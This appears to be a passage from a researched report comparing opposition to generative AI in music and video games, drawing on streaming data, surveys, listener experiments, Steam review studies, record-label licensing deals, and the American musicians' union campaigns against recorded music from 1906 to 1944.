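| AI has 1% of streams, and the service removes the fraud | €998,500 | €1,500 |

Streaming services pay for streams rather than uploads, so an AI song that nobody plays earns nothing and takes no money from anyone else. It can still make new human artists harder to find.

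Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) says that 8% of all streams on the service were fraudulent in 2025. If AI songs had 3% of streams that year and 85% of those streams were fraudulent, AI songs accounted for less than a third of the fraud.

AI songs may make up a larger share of listening on other services. Deezer attributes its low figure to keeping AI songs out of recommendations, and many people discovered The Velvet Sundown through recommendations. Deezer also counts only the AI songs it detects. The company says its tool misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that the tool recognises songs from only certain generators and that people can bypass it.

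*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. AI songs have spread widely, but one track in a library of hundreds would make little difference to anyone's royalties.

### Where musicians could lose more

Even if musicians lose little on average, some can lose a lot, as can some illustrators. Suppose a tenth of the €1 million pool goes to music that people play while they study or fall asleep. If AI takes over half of this listening, human musicians as a whole lose 5% of the pool, but those who make background music lose half of their streaming income.

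AI is likely to succeed in background music because listeners pay little attention to who made it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 people who preferred a calm AI track believed a person had composed it. They might have chosen differently if they had known, but someone who plays music to fall asleep may never check who composed it.

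Streaming figures don't include commissioned music. A composer might charge a small company €800 for the music in an online advert. If the company generates a tune instead, the composer loses the whole fee, but no artist's share of streams changes. Marek, the invented illustrator, lost work in much the same way when publishers began to generate their covers.

The best-known forecast of musicians' losses comes from CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to Deezer's summary, nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. CISAC and Deezer, which took part in the study, both benefit when the industry takes the threat seriously, because CISAC's members want AI companies to pay for licences and Deezer sells technology for detecting AI music.

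Revenue "at risk" also may not all be lost. Deezer's current figures suggest a loss of well under 1% of its pool. For the forecast to come true, AI songs would need a far larger share of listening than they have on Deezer, or AI would have to replace a lot of music that people pay for in other ways.

### Experiments that label the same music

Researchers have also run label experiments with music. For *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) played each of 178 people 18 instrumental clips from a set of 76, all made by AI. One group read that AI had composed the music, and another read that it came from film soundtracks. A third group read that some clips were by people and some by AI, and had to guess which were which.

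The soundtrack group rated how much they liked the clips at 3.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.88 in the AI group and 2.87 in the guessing group. The word "soundtrack" may have raised ratings by bringing films to mind, so the gap may not be due only to the belief that a human composed the music. After the researchers adjusted for listeners' personalities, tastes and attitudes to AI, the gap shrank to 0.21 points, which could be due to chance. The choice of generator mattered more. Suno's clips scored 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

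People who thought better of AI liked the clips more, even in the group that believed they were hearing soundtracks. Some of AI's critics may have recognised AI music by ear. But the researchers measured attitudes after playing the music, so people who enjoyed the clips may also have warmed to AI. In the guessing group, people preferred the clips they thought sounded human, much as readers did with pictures in the AI Art Turing Test.

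Participants raised most of the objections people make to AI pictures. One complained that AI music uses data "without the consent of the artists", while others missed a human touch or worried about musicians' income. Some did not mind who had made a song if it sounded good, and several thought AI music would suit studying or relaxing.

In *Beyond Beauty*, Dunham (2025) found a clearer label effect among visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam. They all heard the same orchestral piece, composed by an AI program called AIVA and recorded by the Sofia Symphonic Orchestra, so Dunham could truthfully credit either. In the larger of two experiments, 372 people rated the piece out of 7. The average rating was 5.33 among those who read that it was by the orchestra and 4.57 among those who read that it was by AIVA.

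The people who read about AIVA may have assumed that no musicians played on the recording. The gap could therefore reflect the value of human performance as well as human composition.

The AI group also reported more stress and worry when they thought about the music's origin, which statistically accounted for part of their lower ratings. Dunham concludes that AI music threatens the belief that only humans are creative, and people who held this belief strongly showed a larger gap in appreciation. But the questions measured how worried people felt but not why, so someone worried about composers losing work could have given the same answers.

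Dunham also measured how much each person's heartbeat varied with their breathing, because this variation tends to fall under stress. In the first experiment, with 50 people, the variation fell during the piece among those who believed AI had made it. The larger experiment did not find this drop overall, but only among people who strongly believed that creativity is human. People who did not hold this belief strongly unexpectedly showed a drop when they thought a human had made the music. These results are weak evidence for an automatic bodily reaction to AI music.

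Listeners may also care more about whether AI made the music in some genres than in others. Stammer and colleagues cite earlier research that found a label effect for classical music but not for electronic music, though their own experiment found no difference between genres.

### Whether listeners can tell, and whether they want labels

In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer (2025). Respondents heard two AI songs and one human-made song, and 97% could not tell which were which.

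That figure suggests that listeners cannot rely on their ears to avoid AI music, but it doesn't prove that they hear no difference. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, someone guessing at random would pass 12.5% of the time, yet only 3% of people passed. People who do worse than chance must share some misleading assumption, perhaps that most songs are human-made. With only three songs, the result also depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

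In the 2026 survey, also of 9,000 people, 80% wanted services to label AI songs, including songs whose makers used AI only as an aid, and 60% thought fully AI-generated songs should stay out of the main charts. Listeners lose no money when IngaRose reaches number one, so those who want AI songs kept out may see a chart place as an honour that a person should win. Brewer and colleagues found similar opposition to letting AI images compete against human art.

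Sixty-nine per cent of respondents also believed that fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods, and 67% that AI could reduce creativity in music. People were more tolerant when AI only helped the artist. Fifty-four per cent would find it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement, but 45% would accept that artist using it to produce, mix or master one.

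Far more people wanted to know which songs were AI-generated than wanted to avoid them. 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Deezer has a commercial interest in demand for labels, but this does not easily explain why so many of the same people would not use a filter.

### What the record labels agreed

The musicians who released a silent album in February 2025 demanded that AI companies ask permission before training on their work. Later that year, record labels that had sued Udio and Suno for copyright infringement began signing licensing deals with them.

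Universal Music Group, which had accused Udio of infringement on an "almost unimaginable scale", was the first to settle. The two companies announced that the settlement included compensation and that they would launch a service in 2026 using a model trained on licensed music (Universal Music Group, 2025). According to Music Connection, Universal's artists and songwriters could opt in and be paid both for the training and for what the model produced.

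Warner Music Group settled with Udio three weeks after Universal made its deal with the company, as Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reports, and then made a deal with Suno. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* says Suno promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. Universal's lawsuit against Suno continued after the Udio deal, according to Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*.

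These agreements help some musicians more than others. Universal's deal with Udio does not cover a musician who releases her own songs, even if Udio trained on her work. By contrast, when American record companies agreed to pay royalties in the 1940s, the money went into a union fund for musicians generally.

The song generator Udio stopped users from downloading their songs as soon as it signed with Universal. Lethbridge Herald's *Universal Music and AI song tool Udio settle lawsuit* (2025) describes a backlash and an apparent exodus of users. Suno, another generator, planned to restrict downloads to paying customers, with a monthly limit, but promised in *A new chapter in music creation* that its professional tool, Studio, would keep unlimited downloads.

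Musicians outside the deals may have to compete with licensed Suno songs for Spotify's royalty pool, but not with songs that cannot leave Udio.

### Services that ban, label or accept AI songs

Streaming services have very different rules on AI music. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) covers the strictest, and The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026) compares those of several other services. Gadget Review's *Another Fake AI Performer Just Reached No. 1 on iTunes* describes Apple Music's AI disclosure tags, which record labels have to supply. Wieduwilt says in *BBC asks why Spotify still has no AI music filter* that Spotify also leaves disclosure to the labels.

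| Service | Treatment of fully AI-generated songs |
|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Bans them, and also bans songs made "in substantial part" by AI |
| Qobuz | Bans them and uses a detection tool to tag them |
| Tidal | Refused them royalties from June 2026; removes them from December 9, 2026 |
| Deezer | Labels them and does not recommend them; deletes those used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
| Apple Music | Accepts them and asks record labels to disclose AI content |
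| Spotify | Accepts them, with voluntary disclosure and no filter |

Voluntary disclosure works badly against people who want to deceive. 404 Media found in June 2026 that many AI tracks on Spotify still had no label. A service that pays royalties from a fixed pool also has little direct reason to exclude AI songs, since its total payout stays the same. Its main risk is losing subscribers who are annoyed by the songs.

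Tidal quickly changed its position on AI music. In June it said that artists should be free to create with AI and that it would not remove their songs. Catlin (2026) reports in *A Major Music Streaming Service Announces Sweeping AI Music Ban* that by November, 60% of the new songs Tidal received were AI-generated, and Suno had made 94% of those. By then, Tidal had removed 66,000 songs that imitated other artists. It still allows musicians to use AI as a tool.

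Tidal said it introduced the ban because musicians should not be "buried under tracks no one asked for" or copied by impostors. Licensing training data does not solve either problem. In June, Tidal had acknowledged a debate over whether songs from properly licensed models deserve royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music*.

### Whether hostility fell after the licences

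If people were hostile to AI music mainly because of consent, licences should have reduced their hostility. Deezer's two surveys allow a rough comparison, because Ipsos carried out the first about three weeks before Universal and Udio announced their deal, and Deezer published the second a year later.

Hostility did not fall. Across the eight countries, the share who feared a loss of creativity rose from 64% to 67%. In the United States, the share who considered AI a valuable tool for musicians fell 17 points to 37%. Over roughly the same period, the number of AI tracks reaching Deezer each day rose from about 50,000 to nearly 90,000, so the extra tracks may have increased hostility while the licences reduced it. Many respondents had also probably never heard of the licences.

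American opinion of AI in music had begun to worsen before the deals could have had much effect. Michigan Public describes a survey by the research company Luminate in which people uncomfortable with AI in music outnumbered those comfortable with it by 13 percentage points in May 2025 and 20 points in November. Respondents were especially negative about new songs in the style of an existing artist, which is one of the uses the licences are meant to allow.

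Several artists' rights groups did not treat the licences as a solution, and in February 2026 they published an open letter called "Say No To Suno". They complained that AI "slop" made from musicians' work was reducing those musicians' earnings from royalty pools. Licensing every song Suno used would resolve their complaint about training, but not their complaints about income and quality.

After learning in June that Suno had trained on her music, the singer SZA told musicians who supported the company that nothing they could say would make it acceptable to her. Elvis Presley's estate sued Suno and argued that AI might prevent anyone from becoming the next Elvis. SZA records for Sony's RCA label, as Presley did, so Warner's licence with Suno does not cover their recordings. Their anger is therefore poor evidence of how artists react when a company has asked their permission and paid them.

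SZA said in March that AI was affecting Black music disproportionately and producing "weird, stereotypical struggle music", another objection that payment would not resolve. The songs credited to Xania Monet, Eddie Dalton and IngaRose are all in styles that Black musicians created.

Record companies seem to want both payment and protection from competition. In July 2026, major labels called for charts around the world to exclude AI songs (Tate, 2026, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*). Two of the three major label groups had already signed licences with music generators, so at least one company that expected to earn money from AI songs apparently wanted to keep them off the charts. These aims are consistent, because a chart place helps a label sell its human artists.

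Udio and Suno both have licences, but Udio has stopped downloads, while Suno's songs can still spread to streaming services. The rights groups named their campaign after Suno, which is weak evidence that musicians mind the threat to their jobs most. However, Suno is also a much larger source of AI songs and might have attracted most of the anger even if it had stopped downloads too.

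## Video games: players and developers compared

On December 18, 2025, the Indie Game Awards named *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* Game of the Year and Best Debut Game. Two days later, the organisers took both prizes back because its developer, the French studio Sandfall Interactive, had used generative AI. A week before the ceremony, as Michigan Public reported, the game had won Game of the Year at The Game Awards, a much bigger event.

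Sandfall had used very little AI. The A.V. Club reports that around the game's release in April, players noticed a pillar covered in posters with AI-generated text and images. Comics Beat quotes the studio's explanation that some of its team had briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make placeholder textures (temporary surface images). Testers missed some of these textures, which Sandfall replaced within five days of release.

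The Indie Game Awards made no exception for small or temporary uses of generative AI. When nominations opened, ScreenHub's *The Indie Game Awards 2025* reported that games developed with it in any fashion were "strictly ineligible". According to PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur over generative AI*, the organisers said that Sandfall had agreed when it entered that it had used no generative AI, then confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had. The organisers may therefore have felt misled, as well as being opposed to AI. The game's director, Guillaume Broche, told an interviewer that the team had tried AI and "it felt wrong". Push Square (2025) reports his promise that people will make everything in the studio's future games.

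The textures were not meant to replace an artist's work in the finished game. The organisers were judging how the studio had worked, and did not complain about how the textures looked. They also withdrew an honour from another game because of its link to a company founded by the weapons dealer Palmer Luckey, a decision Kotaku connects to the awards' progressive values.

Some players thought the decision was harsh, while others thought the rule had to be enforced, according to Total Apex Gaming. Windows Central warned that such a strict rule could encourage studios to keep quiet about minor uses of AI. Many developers evidently still admired the game. In January 2026, the Game Developers Choice Awards, in which developers vote, made it a finalist in eight categories, according to the Epic Games Store.

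Game developers can lose their jobs to AI, but most players don't work in games, so comparing the two groups' views is another way to test how much the threat to jobs explains the backlash.

### What developers think

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual industry event, surveys people who work in games about the impact they think generative AI is having on the industry. GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) gives three years of results.

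| Impact on the industry | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| Positive | 21% | 13% | 7% |

More than 2,300 people answered the latest GDC survey. Over half lived in the United States, and over half had attended the conference in the past ten years. GDC gives a margin of error of three percentage points, which does not account for the possibility that people with strong opinions were more likely to respond.

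GDC also warns against comparing 2026 with earlier years, because it changed the survey and tried to reach more marketers, investors and support staff. But people in business roles tend to think better of AI than artists do, so including more of them should have made the results less negative. Opinion has probably worsened since 2025, though perhaps not by the full 22 points.

Among people in visual and technical arts, 64% thought the impact was negative, compared with 63% in design and writing and 59% in programming. The survey included only about 370 artists and 390 programmers, so the five-point gap between them could be due to chance. Executives and people in business operations were more favourable. In each of those groups, 19% thought the impact was positive, compared with 7% of all respondents.

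This pattern partly matches recent job losses. Designers and writers were the most likely to have lost a job in the past year, at 20%, and people in business operations were the least likely, at 8%. But AI may not have caused many of those layoffs. When GDC asked people affected by layoffs what reasons their employer gave, 43% named restructuring and only 6% named automation or AI. Companies may be reluctant to admit replacing people with software, though, and some workers blamed AI when they answered in their own words.

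A dislike of machine-made art explains programmers' views less well, since their own work is code. But the question was about the whole industry, so a programmer who is happy to use AI for code could still answer "negative" out of concern for artist colleagues. Among the 36% of respondents who used generative AI at work, 47% used it for help with code, 19% to generate assets such as pictures and sounds, and 5% for features that players use directly.

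GDC also asked what guides people's decisions about using AI, and more than 1,600 people replied. About 30% of them opposed any use of it, mainly because of the source of its training data, its energy use and the risk to jobs. GDC sorted the replies with an AI tool, so these results are approximate.

In some replies, the objections overlap. An artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." A studio owner in Norway said they might consider an ethically sourced tool one day, but had no use for one that makes assets, "because creating the game is what gives us joy". By contrast, a director in Washington State who had lost a job to AI called its impact mixed and thought it foolish not to learn about it.

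The narrative lead of *Clair Obscur* told PC Gamer that writing is meant to express a writer's "understanding of the world" and lived experience, and that some of this could be lost in an AI system whose workings nobody can follow. This objection would apply even if writers' jobs were safe.

### What players think

Between October and December 2025, Quantic Foundry (2025), a company that researches players' motivations, asked 1,799 players about generative AI in games. Eighty-five per cent had a negative attitude towards it, and 63% chose the most negative answer.

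These players had come to the company's website for a free profile of their gaming motivations and then agreed to answer more questions. They were probably keener on games than the average player, and casual players may not care how a game's pictures were made. Only some of the extra questions were about AI, though, so critics of AI may have had no special reason to take part.

The shares of players (85%) and developers (52%) who responded negatively are not directly comparable. Quantic Foundry asked how people felt about AI in games, while GDC asked about its impact on the industry and offered a "mixed" answer, which 30% chose. Among developers who chose either "positive" or "negative", 88% chose "negative". The two surveys therefore give no good reason to think that players are more hostile than developers. But if people opposed AI only to protect their own jobs, players should be much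 less hostile, and the surveys suggest that they are not.

Players' attitudes depended on what the AI was used for. They were most negative about artwork, music and sound effects, and story and dialogue. They were more open to AI that adjusts a game's difficulty to suit the player, which 26% viewed positively and 24% neutrally. Either a specific objection to machine-made art or concern for jobs could explain this difference, since AI that draws characters can replace an illustrator, while no studio employs a person to adjust the difficulty for each player at home.

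Players have also disliked new technology that does not replace artists. In an earlier Quantic Foundry survey, from 2024, 79% of respondents had a negative attitude to games based on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Some of the hostility to AI may likewise come from a suspicion that companies adopt fashionable technology to benefit themselves rather than players.

In that 2024 survey, 46% were negative about AI-generated quests and dialogue. When the company asked about them separately in late 2025, 77% were negative about quests and 83% about dialogue. Younger players were the most hostile. Only 3% of those aged 13 to 17 were positive about AI in games, compared with 22% of those aged 45 and over. In the label experiments, by contrast, older people showed the stronger bias against AI art.

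### Steam's disclosure rule

Players' purchases and reviews can be used to check what they tell researchers. In January 2024, Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, began requiring developers to disclose on a game's store page their use of generative AI. Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games, which runs a rival shop, has argued that such notices "make no sense" because AI will be involved in nearly all future games.

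Valve narrowed Steam's AI disclosure rule in January 2026. Developers now have to disclose AI material that players see or hear in the game or its marketing, but not AI tools used only behind the scenes. Lynch (2026) complained in *Steam Quietly Changes AI Disclosure Rules* that this lets developers hide how they make games. A studio that replaced every AI placeholder before release would not need a notice on Steam, but it would still be ineligible for the Indie Game Awards.

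Disclosure notices on Steam have not stopped developers from using AI. For *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz checked 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. By the end of that period, about one in three new games disclosed using AI. Games that disclosed AI were about 55% as likely to reach 100 reviews as other games released in the same month.

Steam does not publish sales figures, so researchers use the number of reviews as a rough substitute. Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, counted the reviews that paid games received in their first month. Games that disclosed AI use averaged four reviews and the rest averaged seven, according to Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that Burton, after adjusting for publisher, developer experience and type of game, estimated that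 using AI reduced reviews by about 53%.

A 53% reduction means about four fewer reviews for a game that would otherwise have received seven. By fragwyz's rule of thumb of 30 sales per review, that is roughly 110 lost sales. A game that would have received 7,000 reviews would lose more than 110,000 sales. Burton found that the reduction was larger for more established developers and that AI made no difference to low-quality games.

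But a lack of money or skill could lead a developer both to use AI and to make a game that few people want. Burton calculates that a hidden factor could explain the result if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and reduced reviews by 22%. A very small budget could plausibly do both. Some games with AI material sell extremely well, including *The Finals*, which used AI extensively.

Among less successful games, fragwyz found that 72% of AI disclosures mentioned pictures and 8% mentioned voices. Among successful games, the figures were 57% and 24%. Players may mind AI voices less than AI pictures, but the difference could also arise because successful games tend to have bigger budgets and more dialogue to record.

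### How much of the low ratings is about AI

Games that disclose AI also get worse reviews. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, analysed 508,192 English-language Steam reviews. They compared games that disclose generative AI with games known for procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from rules. Reviewers recommended the AI games 68.4% of the time and the procedural games 86.3%.

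Players have accepted procedural generation for decades, even though, like generative AI, it automates work that a designer could do by hand. Bazzaz and Cooper think this is because it gives players something they want, such as a different dungeon each time, whereas developers mostly use generative AI to save money. Procedural generation also didn't learn from other people's pictures, so the objection that artists hadn't consented to the use of their work never applied to it.

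Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and about half of those still recommended the game. Without these reviews, the recommendation rate would rise from 68.4% to about 69.3%, which would close only about one point of the 18-point gap. Most of the gap must come from reviewers who either disliked the AI material without mentioning it or disliked something else about the game.

The gap also varied widely by genre and price. It was 27.5 points for action games but under 2 for simulations, and 8 points for paid games but 33 for free ones. If players marked games down simply for using AI, the gap should have been more consistent. Differences in quality and budget probably explain much of the gap. But players who refuse to play games that use AI rarely review them, so reviews leave out some of the strongest opposition.

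In a smaller study, *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words associated with criticism of AI. These words were about 5 percentage points more common for games with an AI notice, but the comparison included only 19 games without one, so the difference could be due to chance. The search terms included "lazy" and "soulless", which players used about bad games long before image generators existed.

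A better test would use games whose developers added the notice after release. According to fragwyz, 22% of the AI games with significant revenue did so, in one case 20 months later. If reviews worsened as soon as the notice appeared, while the game stayed the same, the notice would be the likely cause.

The dispute over *Clair Obscur* did no visible damage to its sales. The game had sold 3.3 million copies 33 days after release and more than 5 million by October 8, 2025, according to Sandfall Interactive and Kepler Interactive's *Clair Obscur* (2025). It had passed 8 million by its first anniversary in April 2026, according to Gematsu's *Clair Obscur* (2026). Sales averaged roughly 390,000 a month between late May and October, and roughly 460,000 a month from then until April. Christmas and the game's many other awards must have helped, so the dispute could still have put off some buyers,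 even though the AI textures had been removed from the game months earlier.

### Whether players object on developers' behalf

Players can oppose AI to protect other people's jobs. There was only weak evidence that sympathy with artists explained the results of the label experiments, but some Steam reviewers express it directly. Bazzaz and Cooper's team read 600 reviews that mentioned AI. One reviewer told a developer, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." Another enjoyed a free game but gave it a thumbs down, believing that accepting AI art in small games would teach big publishers that it is "ok to screw artists over".

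The second reviewer had not lost a job or money and had no complaint about the game's quality. The threat to jobs can evidently make people hostile even when the jobs belong to strangers.

The most common complaint in these reviews, however, was that AI material was a sign the developer had not cared enough. Reviewers pointed to hands with extra fingers, robotic voices and translations that nobody seemed to have checked, and some began to doubt the parts people had made. Others felt deceived because they found more AI in a game than the developer had admitted in its notice. Bazzaz and Cooper deliberately chose negative reviews for 70% of their sample, so it cannot show how common each view is among players in general.

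Players also have a financial interest in how studios use AI. Several reviewers thought it unfair to charge for AI-generated content. A player who expects studios to save money with AI and keep prices the same has a reason to object, even if AI doesn't threaten their job.

People may also enjoy a game less because they believe AI made it. In an earlier experiment that Bazzaz and Cooper describe, people played short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and the puzzle game *Sokoban* without knowing whether a person or AI had made them. They guessed little better than chance, but found the levels they attributed to AI less fun and more frustrating. However, as in the AI Art Turing Test, they may have judged a level's quality first and based their guess on that.

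Some reviewers accepted AI when it did not replace an artist. One disliked "AI slop" but approved of a developer who had used AI to sharpen a game's original artwork. Others enjoyed games built around conversations with an AI character, whose dialogue no writer could script in full. These exceptions are consistent with both concern for artists' jobs and the view that a person should make the art.

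A few reviewers complained that a developer had not used AI, usually because the translation was poor and AI could have fixed it quickly. Translators need paid work as much as illustrators do, so these players were not defending every job that AI threatens.

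## Musicians against recorded music, 1906 to 1944

In the early twentieth century, American musicians fought over recorded music in a dispute similar to today's over AI art, and their leaders were unusually frank about their motives. They objected first to player pianos and phonographs, then to sound films, and finally stopped making records for more than two years.

### Sousa and the amateurs

John Philip Sousa, the bandleader who composed *The Stars and Stripes Forever*, warned in *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906) that machines were replacing "human skill, intelligence, and soul".

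He feared most for amateurs. Many working-class families owned a piano, violin or banjo, and somebody had to practise if the family wanted music at home. Once families had a machine, he argued, children would stop practising and teachers would lose their pupils, until only professionals and machines remained. Children who heard nothing but phonographs would sing like them, "without soul or expression". He was therefore objecting to machine-made music itself as well as to the loss of skill.

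Sousa admitted that he was "swayed in part by personal interest". A record company could buy one copy of a march, make thousands of recordings of it and pay the composer nothing. He called this practice the "immediate occasion" of his essay, because Congress was considering a bill to give composers control over recordings of their music.

Even Sousa's concern for amateurs had a financial side. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, explains that people who played Sousa's marches at home bought his sheet music and then tickets to his concerts. If they stopped playing and only listened, he stood to lose much of that income. Sousa also knew from experience that the public had little sympathy for unpaid composers. As a young man he had conducted an unauthorised production of Gilbert and Sullivan's *H.M.S. Pinafore*, and audiences had loved it. Warfield concludes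 that Sousa wrote the essay mainly for money, though his concern for amateurs may have been sincere.

Critics at the time noticed that royalties would pay composers but would not address the complaint that children would stop practising the piano. Sousa's own band had released several hundred recordings by 1905, though he told Congress that he had taken no personal part in them.

In 1909, Congress gave composers the right to control recordings of their new music. But once a composer had let one company record a piece, any other company could record it for a royalty of two cents a copy. In his essay, Sousa had hinted that he might keep his music off records if he ever gained control of it, but his band went on recording. When he met Thomas Edison, the phonograph's inventor, in 1923, he said Edison had done "more to promote good taste in music" than anyone else, and he no longer mentioned the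 danger to amateurs.

In 1926 Sousa again linked approval to payment when he wrote about radio, predicting a long and merry life for it if it paid "a proper reward to the composers". This suggests that payment had influenced his earlier change of mind, though he may have had other reasons to change it over those fourteen years.

### The end of the cinema orchestra

Cinema musicians had no compositions to license, so a composer's royalty could not help them. About 22,000 musicians accompanied silent films in American cinemas in 1926, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), which draws on the historian Robin Kelley. Sound equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year. A cinema that dismissed such an orchestra could recover the price of the equipment in two to four months.

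The number of American cinemas with sound equipment rose from 1,300 at the start of 1929 to 13,128 two years later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Effects of Technological Changes upon Employment in the Amusement Industry* (1931) measured the loss of jobs using a union levy on theatre musicians' pay. The number of musicians who paid it fell from 19,780 in the year to mid-1929 to 9,795 two years later.

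The Depression began as sound films were spreading, and it could also have cost musicians their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Effects of Technological Changes upon Employment in the Motion-Picture Theaters of Washington* (1931) examined Washington because its researchers believed the city had suffered less from the Depression than others of its size. Sound films had displaced 60% of the musicians in Washington's white cinemas and 91% of those in its segregated Black cinemas. Since these losses were at least as heavy as those nationwide, sound films probably caused most of the national decline.

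Cinema chains claimed to have hired more projectionists than they had dismissed musicians. But the projectionists' union, which also included stagehands, grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931, and Washington's cinemas employed about as many projectionists as before. In any case, the new projectionists were not the musicians who had been dismissed.

### Advertisements about the soul of art

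The American Federation of Musicians, the players' union, fought back with newspaper advertisements, the first of which ran in about 600 papers in October 1929. It showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. Exhibitors Herald-World (1929), a film trade paper, quotes the union's warning that "the soul of art is lost in mechanization". In a later ad, which Gizmodo's *Robots vs. Musicians* reproduces, the union predicted "corruption of taste – destruction of art". Many ads carried a coupon that readers could send in to join a Music Defense League.

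The union asked readers to defend music, not to pity unemployed musicians. It presented even the small number of players the new system needed as a problem for art. In an ad quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, the union said that 300 musicians in Hollywood supplied thousands of theatres and asked whether so few could "nurture artistic progress".

Joseph Weber, the union's president, explained the strategy to its June 1931 convention in *President Weber's Annual Report* (Weber, 1931). He told delegates that when a machine takes people's jobs, "no appeal to the public sympathy suffices", so the union "had to interest the public in its own behalf" by persuading audiences that they were being cheated. He expected cinemas to rehire musicians as opinion turned against recorded music. He thought that pickets and boycotts would only advertise sound films, and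 that refusing to play for the films would make the union look ridiculous when millions wanted to see them.

Weber's speech is strong evidence that the union talked about art in order to save jobs, but he may have been sincere about art too. In the same report he told fellow musicians, who needed no persuading, that music "does not lend itself to mechanization". He was also open with journalists about the threat to jobs. In 1929 he told TIME's *Music* that about 10,000 musicians were out of work and that the campaign would warn of a threat to both culture and livelihoods.

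But Weber's idea of what counted as real music closely matched his members' interests. He accepted live music on the radio because it was "directly transmitted", and opposed only music "embalmed" in a recording. Yet the union had argued in its ads that music needs human contact, and a family listening to the radio has no more contact with the players than a cinema audience listening to a recording. The obvious difference for the union was that live radio still employed musicians.

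### Coupons and cinema tickets

In March 1930, the union announced that 1,785,229 people had joined the Music Defense League in sixty days. By 1932 Weber put the membership at 3 million. But joining took little more than mailing a coupon, and members did not have to avoid sound films.

Audiences kept buying tickets. Allegro reports that weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. Weber's figure in 1931 was only 16 million for the United States and Canada together, so these totals are uncertain. But *The Birth of the Talkies* also describes a boom, quoting a film executive who said in July 1929 that cinemas were doing 30% more business than a year earlier.

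Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) collects sceptical newspaper editorials from 1930. A New Jersey paper doubted that cinema music had been very good before sound films, and a Wisconsin paper thought recordings were as good as most local orchestras. A Montana paper pointed out that recorded music was cheaper and could reach isolated towns. These writers were comparing recordings with the live music their readers had heard, which might have been three players or an organist.

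Weber claimed that the campaign was working, because films with continuous music had become rare and filmed musicals were failing, but audiences may have just grown tired of musicals. The number of musicians working in theatres fell by another 4,000 in the year he was describing. He also credited the ads with protecting the wages of those who still had jobs, but his warning to the cinema chains probably did more. They had dropped their demand for lower pay after he warned them of a dispute that would affect all their theatres and film studios.

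The union stopped the ads at the end of 1931, after spending about $1.1 million. In 1936 its New York branch tried pickets and a boycott. In a letter to the *New York Times*, the branch called the campaign a "fight for reemployment" and denied that it was "a fight against canned music", though its placards demanded "living music". The branch gave up in July 1937, after the national union had refused to help and had rejected the branch's proposal to ban recording.

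### The recording ban

James Petrillo, who became the union's president in 1940, tried the ban anyway. From August 1, 1942, he forbade members to make records for sale, with no exception for symphony orchestras or soloists. Members could still play live, including on the radio. DownBeat (2024) reports that Petrillo believed records had taken up to 60% of live music jobs.

Petrillo could enforce the ban because record companies needed his members. According to University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*, the companies stockpiled recordings before the deadline and searched their old catalogues for possible hits. *1942-1944*, a short history of the strike, adds that Frank Sinatra and Bing Crosby were able to release songs without instruments because the union did not count singers as musicians.

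When a senator asked Petrillo what he wanted, he replied, "We want more work." NAB (1943), the broadcasters' trade association, printed the exchange. Another senator argued that the bandleader Paul Whiteman and his musicians profited when radio stations played their records. Petrillo said he had no interest in making Whiteman richer, but wanted to use Whiteman "as a club to put some of our unemployed people to work".

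In February 1943, the union offered to end the ban if record companies paid it a fixed royalty to distribute to unemployed musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* calls the idea novel because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by technology. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone would control, and asked the National War Labor Board to order the musicians back to work. Petrillo rejected the senators' request to lift the ban even briefly.

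Two smaller companies, Decca and Capitol, settled in 1943, but RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. Motion Picture Herald (1944) reports Petrillo's estimate that the royalties would add $4 million a year to the union's fund, which he said would "spread musical culture and give employment".

The musicians who played on the records did not receive these royalties, though they had given up recording work for 27 months. In *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), a critic writing for Local 802 AFM, the union's New York branch, calls Petrillo the recording musicians' "enemy" and says the strike cost them millions of dollars in wages.

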